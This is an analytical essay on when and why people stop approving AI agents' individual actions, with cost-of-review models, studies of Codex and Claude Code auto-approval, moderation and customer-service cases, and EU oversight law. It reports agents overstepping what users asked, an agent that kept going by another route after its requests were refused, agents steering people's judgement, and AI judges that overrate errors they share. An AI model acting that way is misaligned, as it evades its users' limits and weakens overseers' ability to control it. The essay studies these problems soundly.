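In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of an agent's work, in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked. They found that most of the overreach went ahead because a person had explicitly approved it.

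Judgement calls are harder to check than dangerous commands, because there may be no single right answer. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Without random assignment, the analysts and the agent might have agreed because both had picked the better option. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work. *Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that the trial covered four choices in one farming analysis, and that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences.

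For approval to matter, a refusal also has to change what the agent does. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues rejected several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach stayed within the limits.

### A program that approves

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced most human approvals in Codex, its coding agent. Most actions run in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 had to go outside it. A second agent reviewed these, approving 713 and rejecting seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

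If each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, the user's work falls from two hours to 30 seconds. A user who handles only those three requests acts as a supervisor and could oversee many agents at once. By April 2026, this mode accounted for most of the text that the desktop version of Codex processed within OpenAI.

Anthropic made a similar check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Many people therefore stopped approving individual actions when Anthropic changed a setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has independently of its capability, and these defaults are a good example.

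The change also fits the scale explanation if scale is measured across all of a supplier's users. One user could hardly afford to build and test a reliable checker, but a company can spread the cost over all its users, much as Li and colleagues' vision systems become worthwhile when many firms share them. The change is limited to low-stakes work, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

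In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86.4%. At those rates, if someone switched to automatic approval and ran eight times as many commands, about as many dangerous ones would get through as before. The evidence from real sessions is weaker because users chose the approval mode themselves, so those using automatic approval may have been doing different work from those approving manually. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

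### Code and research at Anthropic

AI companies use their own agents more heavily than most customers do. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. That month, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at 80%, and The Decoder put it at over 90%.

The Next Web also reports that human review had become the bottleneck. Suppose reviewing one engineer's daily output used to take 20 minutes, and with agents the engineer produces 30 times as much code. At the same pace, the review would take ten hours. Reviewers would have to read less closely, leave some of the checking to software, or let code pile up. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how long people spend on each change, so it can't show how much of this review is effective.

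Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers research as well as code. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. "Led" means people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous by the company's definition, which requires more than the absence of an individual operator.

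Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at the same time that August, so giving each its own operator would have required as many people on duty. The agents made over a billion decisions that month, or more than 370 a second. If a person could judge one decision in five seconds, reviewing them all would have required almost 1,900 people on duty at all times. The company instead relies partly on automatic monitoring, which blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 that month. Investigating all of those would be enough work to keep a team busy.

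Volume best explains why people don't approve each decision, as it does for Starlink's manoeuvres. It is a weaker explanation for the rise from under 1% to 26%. The company ran more agents over those six months, but its models also improved, and a company that builds models has other reasons to use them, such as learning where they fail.

### Content moderation

Social media companies stopped having people approve most individual moderation decisions before language-model agents existed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain to users why they removed or restricted content, and all but small platforms must send a copy of each explanation to a public database. Platforms also report there whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a person.

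The database has received billions of these statements since 2023, far too many for people to have considered each case. The share of decisions that were automated across all platforms would be hard to interpret, because it would combine decisions about shopping listings, posts and videos, and each company classifies its own decisions. "Fully automated" can also include removing an exact copy of a video that a person has already judged. TikTok, for example, said in August 2025 that automation found and removed over 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules.

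When the pandemic began in spring 2020, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube removed over 11 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. It reversed about half of the removals that users appealed, up from about a quarter. The company had chosen to accept more wrongful removals in order to reduce the amount of harmful material on the site. Later that year, it gave more of the work back to human reviewers.

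YouTube received an enormous number of uploads both before and after its reviewers returned, so volume can't explain why they came back. They had been handling the cases that software got wrong. Low stakes made the experiment possible, since YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video. In moderation, the easy, numerous and reversible cases overlap so much that totals can't show which quality matters most.

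### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and, by the company's estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. If each worked 160 hours a month, a chat replaced about three minutes of a person's time. Many of the questions must have been simple, unless staff usually handled several chats at once. The two-thirds figure counts chats handled, so it could include customers who gave up without an answer.

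In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company kept using the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The difficulty of some conversations is a more likely reason for this change than low volume, since there were still enough chats to justify automation.

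In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. Even by the bank's figure, the bot had saved each of the 45 workers about nine calls a working day, far less than a full day's work.

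## Which AI agent deployments are likely to lose oversight first

A company that has a person approve an AI agent's actions pays for every approval but benefits only when the person stops a mistake. Reviewing one action is worth its cost while

c < p × q × L

where c is the cost of the review, including any delay, p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and L is the loss that catching it avoids. L is small if the company could easily undo the mistake later.

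### A refund, a code change and a payment

Suppose a $20 refund takes a minute to check, a code change takes 15 minutes and a $500,000 payment takes half an hour. The table uses illustrative costs and error rates.

| Action | c | p | q | L | p × q × L | Error rate at which review just pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $0.50 | 2% | 80% | $20 | $0.32 | 3.1% |
| Code change | $20 | 5% | 50% | $2,000 | $50 | 2% |
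| Large payment | $25 | 0.1% | 90% | $400,000 | $360 | 1 in 14,400 |

On these figures, the company should stop reviewing refunds and keep reviewing code changes and payments. The payment agent makes the fewest mistakes, but reviewing its work saves the most money, because one bad payment costs as much as 16,000 reviews.

Companies seldom know q, the share of errors that reviewers catch, though it matters as much as the error rate. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing a code change would prevent $5 of losses instead of $50, and would cost more than it saves. A company whose reviewers are careless therefore has a sound financial reason to drop review, even though its code is no safer.

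Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents lowers q over time, because people who answer many prompts stop paying attention, and when agents do most of the work, people lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing a program's suggestions also hold for agents that act by themselves.

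Better tools may lower c without raising q. In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a log of an agent's steps. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would measure q directly.

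An agent's average error rate can also be a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because it was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

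### How scale matters after all

The number of actions doesn't affect whether review is worth paying for. A shop that issues a million refunds pays a thousand times as much for review as one that issues a thousand, but it also prevents a thousand times as much loss, so both shops should make the same choice. Buying driverless trucks is different because a large fleet spreads a fixed cost over more vehicles.

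*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives a similar result and then adds the possibility that one unreviewed mistake leads to others. Its formula for the expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one of them, and β measures how strongly mistakes spread. If β is zero, a company should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If mistakes spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the paper's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should have about a fifth of its actions reviewed, while one at 80% of the review cost should have almost all of them reviewed. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, so it exaggerates the value of review.

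Scale matters once a company can replace reviewers with an automatic check. Suppose a check for code changes costs $200,000 a year plus $1 per change and catches as many mistakes as a person. If it saves $19 per change compared with human review, it pays for itself at about 10,500 changes a year. A similar check for payments might catch 80% of mistakes where people catch 90%. If the company saved $24 per payment on review but lost an extra $40 to mistakes, the switch would lose money at any volume.

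Volume also provides evidence about p. By the 3/n rule, showing that payments go wrong less than once in 14,400 times takes 43,200 payments without a mistake. A company that makes ten large payments a week would need 83 years to make that many. Showing that code changes go wrong less than 2% of the time takes only 150 changes without a mistake, which a busy team could complete in days.

Volume also matters when reviewers are scarce. If a company has two people who can each review 30 code changes a day and its agents produce 600, then 540 go unreviewed, even though reviewing each would cost $20 and prevent $50 of losses. The company should hire 18 more reviewers, but it may not find them quickly. Until then, it can review the riskiest changes or slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and pausing low-priority agents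 when the queue exceeds it.

### How agents differ from trucks

A second haul truck costs millions of dollars, while a second copy of an agent costs only the computing it uses. The cost of equipment therefore keeps fewer small users from automating with agents than with trucks. The number of agents running is also a poor measure of scale, because a company can start a thousand copies for an afternoon and then shut them down. The number of near-identical runs is a better measure.

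A truck does one job, whereas the same general-purpose model can issue refunds and draft contracts. Its supplier can spread development costs over thousands of tasks, including rare ones that would never justify their own software. Evidence of safety is harder to apply across tasks, since a million correct refunds are little evidence that the model drafts contracts well.

Each company still has to connect the agent to its own systems, decide what the agent may change, and tidy up records that only its staff understand. Like the radio network at a mine, this integration work is a fixed cost. If it costs $100,000 a year and the agent saves $2 per case, the company needs 50,000 cases a year to break even. Smaller companies will probably have to wait for agents built into software they already use.

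### Faults that copies share

Human employees make different mistakes on different days, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten copies of the same model as forecasters and found an average correlation of about 0.68 between their errors. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

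N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets. Kim and colleagues tested models that are now old, and answering exam questions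 is very different from making payments, so the correlation between today's agents could be higher or lower.

This weakens the case for letting one model check another. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its actions and an independent checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, 0.5% of the agent's actions are uncaught mistakes. If the checker tends to make some of the same mistakes as the agent and misses half, the figure rises to 2.5%. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, because they marked answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes themselves.

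Shared faults can make the worst day much worse without changing the average loss. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance per day of making a $10,000 mistake. The average loss is $100,000 a day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents go wrong on a typical day. If all the agents share one fault, nothing happens on most days, but about once every three years the company loses $100 million in a day. The review rule is based only on the average loss, so a company that couldn't survive such a day should be more cautious than the rule requires.

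The danger extends beyond one company, and no company can detect it from its own error rate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when many agents share a model, the important question is whether they fail together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that relying on a few model and cloud providers creates a single point of failure.

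People can find a fault shared by every copy of an agent by checking a small sample. If a bad update makes the agent mishandle one case in five, someone who checks 20 random cases and recognises every mistake has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. The company can then stop every copy at once. This works well for refunds, which the company can correct later, but badly for payments it can't recover.

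### The likely order

In the five industries, full autonomy came first where machines could do the job, owners could show that it was safe, and conversion didn't cost too much. The order below applies the same conditions, and the review rule, to AI agents. It ranks deployments by how soon people are likely to stop approving individual actions in advance. People may still read logs, check samples and handle exceptions after that.

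| Order | Deployment | Reason | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding steps in an isolated test area | Software can test and undo them, and one supplier's check serves all its users | Most developers still approve each step at the end of 2028 |
| 2 | Small refunds and routine customer requests | A review costs more than the losses it prevents on average, and customers report many mistakes | Large retailers stop approving changes to live software first |
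| 3 | Matching invoices to orders | Records make mistakes easy to find, but each company has to connect its own systems | Companies keep approving routine matches after they stop approving changes to live software |
| 4 | Changes to live software | Companies can test and often reverse them, but one fault can affect every customer | Companies stop approving these before small refunds |
| 5 | Rejecting job applicants | There are many cases, but mistakes are hard to see and harm outsiders | Employers stop approving rejections before changes to live software |
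| 6 | Large payments and deletion of vital records | Mistakes are very expensive, and there are too few cases to prove that they are rare | Companies stop approving these before changes to live software, with no new way to reverse them |

The top and bottom of the ranking are the most certain. Refunds come first because they are numerous, easy to check and easy to correct, so a company can learn the agent's error rate within weeks and survive if its estimate is wrong. Large payments come last because, although they are easy to carry out, a company makes few of them and may lose the money for good. The middle is less certain. For example, live software could move up if companies get better at reversing bad changes.

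If each company has to build its own check for one of these tasks, large companies should stop approving actions first. If a supplier builds the check and sells it to everyone, small companies should stop at about the same time as large ones, as small quarries could once they had an affordable kit. Finding the same delay between large and small companies in both cases would count against this explanation.

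People will probably also keep approving plans after they stop approving individual steps, since Claude Code users already reject plans far more often than commands. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a similar check on a much larger scale, requiring developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This prediction is wrong if people stop reading plans while they still approve individual commands.

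### An easy, rare task and a hard, frequent one

Booking an office's annual boiler service is easy but happens once a year, while assessing insurance claims is hard but happens a million times a year at a large insurer. The difficulty explanation predicts that people will stop approving an AI agent's bookings first, and the scale explanation predicts that they will stop approving its claim assessments first.

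Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes to check a booking made by an AI agent, at a cost of $1. If the agent gets 2% of these bookings wrong, the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, and each mistake costs $40, then review prevents an average of 72 cents in losses per booking. That is less than the review costs, so it isn't worth doing, no matter how rare this kind of booking is.

Suppose an insurer's agent gets 10% of claims wrong, each uncaught mistake costs $500, and review costs $10 per claim and catches 60% of mistakes. Review prevents $30 of losses per claim, so the insurer should keep it. But if the insurer could spend $5 million a year to cut the error rate to 3%, review would prevent only $9 of losses per claim, less than it costs, and the insurer could stop. Before counting the $5 million, the combined cost of review and uncaught mistakes would fall from $30 to $15 per claim. That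 saving would cover the investment at about 333,000 claims a year, so a large insurer would make it, while one with 10,000 claims would keep its reviewers.

The boiler booking should therefore be the first to stop needing human approval if a general-purpose agent already has access to the office's email and calendar. If the agent needed a new connection to the boiler company's old booking system, nobody would build one, and a person would keep making the booking. Habit could also delay the change, because few people would change a setting to save a dollar a year. The supplier's default setting will probably determine whether approval is needed, and it will cover rare tasks as well as common ones. If insurers stop approving individual claims while most people still approve simple errands that their agents can already do, scale matters more than this analysis suggests.

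### Companies that stop checking too soon

The review rule describes what makes financial sense for whoever pays the reviewer, which may not be safe for anyone else. Suppose an employer pays $10 to review each rejected job application. The agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes. If wrongly rejecting a good applicant costs the employer $200, review saves the employer an average of only $5 per application, so the employer will stop paying for it. If the mistake also costs the applicant $20,000, review prevents an average of $505 in total losses per application.

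In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect more AI work to go unchecked. In their model, computing makes work cheaper to automate, while the cost of checking it depends on the reviewer's wage and experience and on how long the results take to appear. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone". Companies deploy unchecked agents for this work because they keep the gains while other people bear some of the losses. Automating junior jobs also means that fewer people gain the experience to review work well.

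The model is theoretical, and its prediction of a widening gap depends on computing improving much faster than people's ability to check agents' work. Catalini and colleagues note that better monitoring tools and training could narrow the gap. Companies would also have reason to spend more on checking if they were liable for the harm their agents cause.

Delay can have the same effect as high review costs. If waiting half an hour for approval of a large payment would lose a $500 discount, c rises from $25 to $525, which is more than the $360 that review saves. A company whose rivals let their agents act without waiting for approval may face such a cost on every transaction.

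Some companies seem to be moving too fast. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports on a survey by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics of 1,754 business and government leaders. Of these leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. These figures don't show that the decisions were harmful, and some of the 41% may have good controls on the agents that matter most.

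### What European law requires

Law could keep people involved even where a company would save money by removing them. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, which is one reason that task comes late in the ranking.

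The Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so a supervisor who watches many cases and can stop the system might satisfy it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

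These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore have at least another year to build systems that run with little or no human approval, and some may find it expensive to add people later.

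The law also can't guarantee a high q. An employer could assign a person to review every rejection but allow only five seconds for each, which would make the oversight mostly formal.

### Oversight that returns

Companies can restore human approval after removing it. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two VentureBeat surveys of businesses that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

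A change that large in one month is suspicious, because each survey reached a different group of volunteers and the August one had only 140 respondents. More of them had the final say over buying AI than in July, but the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The surveys didn't establish a cause, but experience of failure may be one. Among August respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% said at least one AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

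After an incident, a company may add automatic monitoring instead of restoring human approval. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automatic monitoring that look for unauthorised behaviour by agents so that people can step in before an incident gets worse. A serious incident raises a company's estimates of p and L, which makes every kind of check more worthwhile. But it doesn't make human reviewers faster or cheaper, so a company whose agents take millions of actions has more reason to add automatic checks than to bring back individual approvals. If companies with high volumes respond to incidents mainly by hiring people to approve each action, the ranking gives too much weight to the cost of review.

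### Forecasts that disagree

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted in March that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. It also expects many companies to shut down autonomous agents, according to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027*. Both forecasts could come true, because a company that shuts down one failed agent may keep dozens of others. In May, Gartner (2026) described the highest level of autonomy as one where people review exceptions, logs and overall results instead of individual decisions. This is close to the oversight predicted for deployments at the top of the ranking.

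Economists disagree about the longer term. Catalini and colleagues call the present human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable", while Li and colleagues expect people and AI to keep sharing many tasks because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. However, Li and colleagues model who does the work, whereas Catalini and colleagues are mainly concerned with who checks it. A company could keep people for the hardest 7% of a task without having anyone check the AI's work on the other 93%.
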